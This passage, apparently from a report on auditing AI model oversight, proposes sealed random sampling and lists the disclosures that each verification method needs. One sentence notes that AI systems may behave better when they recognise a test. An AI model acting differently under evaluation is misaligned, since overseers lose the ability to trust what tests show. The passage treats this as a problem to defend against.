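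Officials might take more care over files they expect the reviewer to read. deVadoss proposes a remedy for a similar problem with AI systems, which may behave better when they recognise a test. The auditor picks a random sample in advance, publishes a sealed commitment to it and reveals the sample only after the cases are over. A reviewer could likewise seal a list of case numbers in January and open it in December.

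### What each method needs

| Method | Disclosures it requires |
|---|---|
| Replication | Dated criteria, the list of covered models, and the measured value or range for each model |
| Comparing similar models | Scores with margins of error, test versions, decisions, dates and written reasons |
| Statistics | Every request, including pending and withdrawn ones, with the firm's size, the type of model, the dates and the outcome |
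| Sealed commitment | A numbered hash before any review, then the full rule and the random string on a fixed date |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments to the rule, the facts and the outcome, with a proof for each decision |
| Verifiable evaluation | Hashes of the model and the test, the signed score, the software that ran the test, and a count of unfinished runs |
| Cleared reviewer | All files to the reviewer, and a public report with a reason for every gap |
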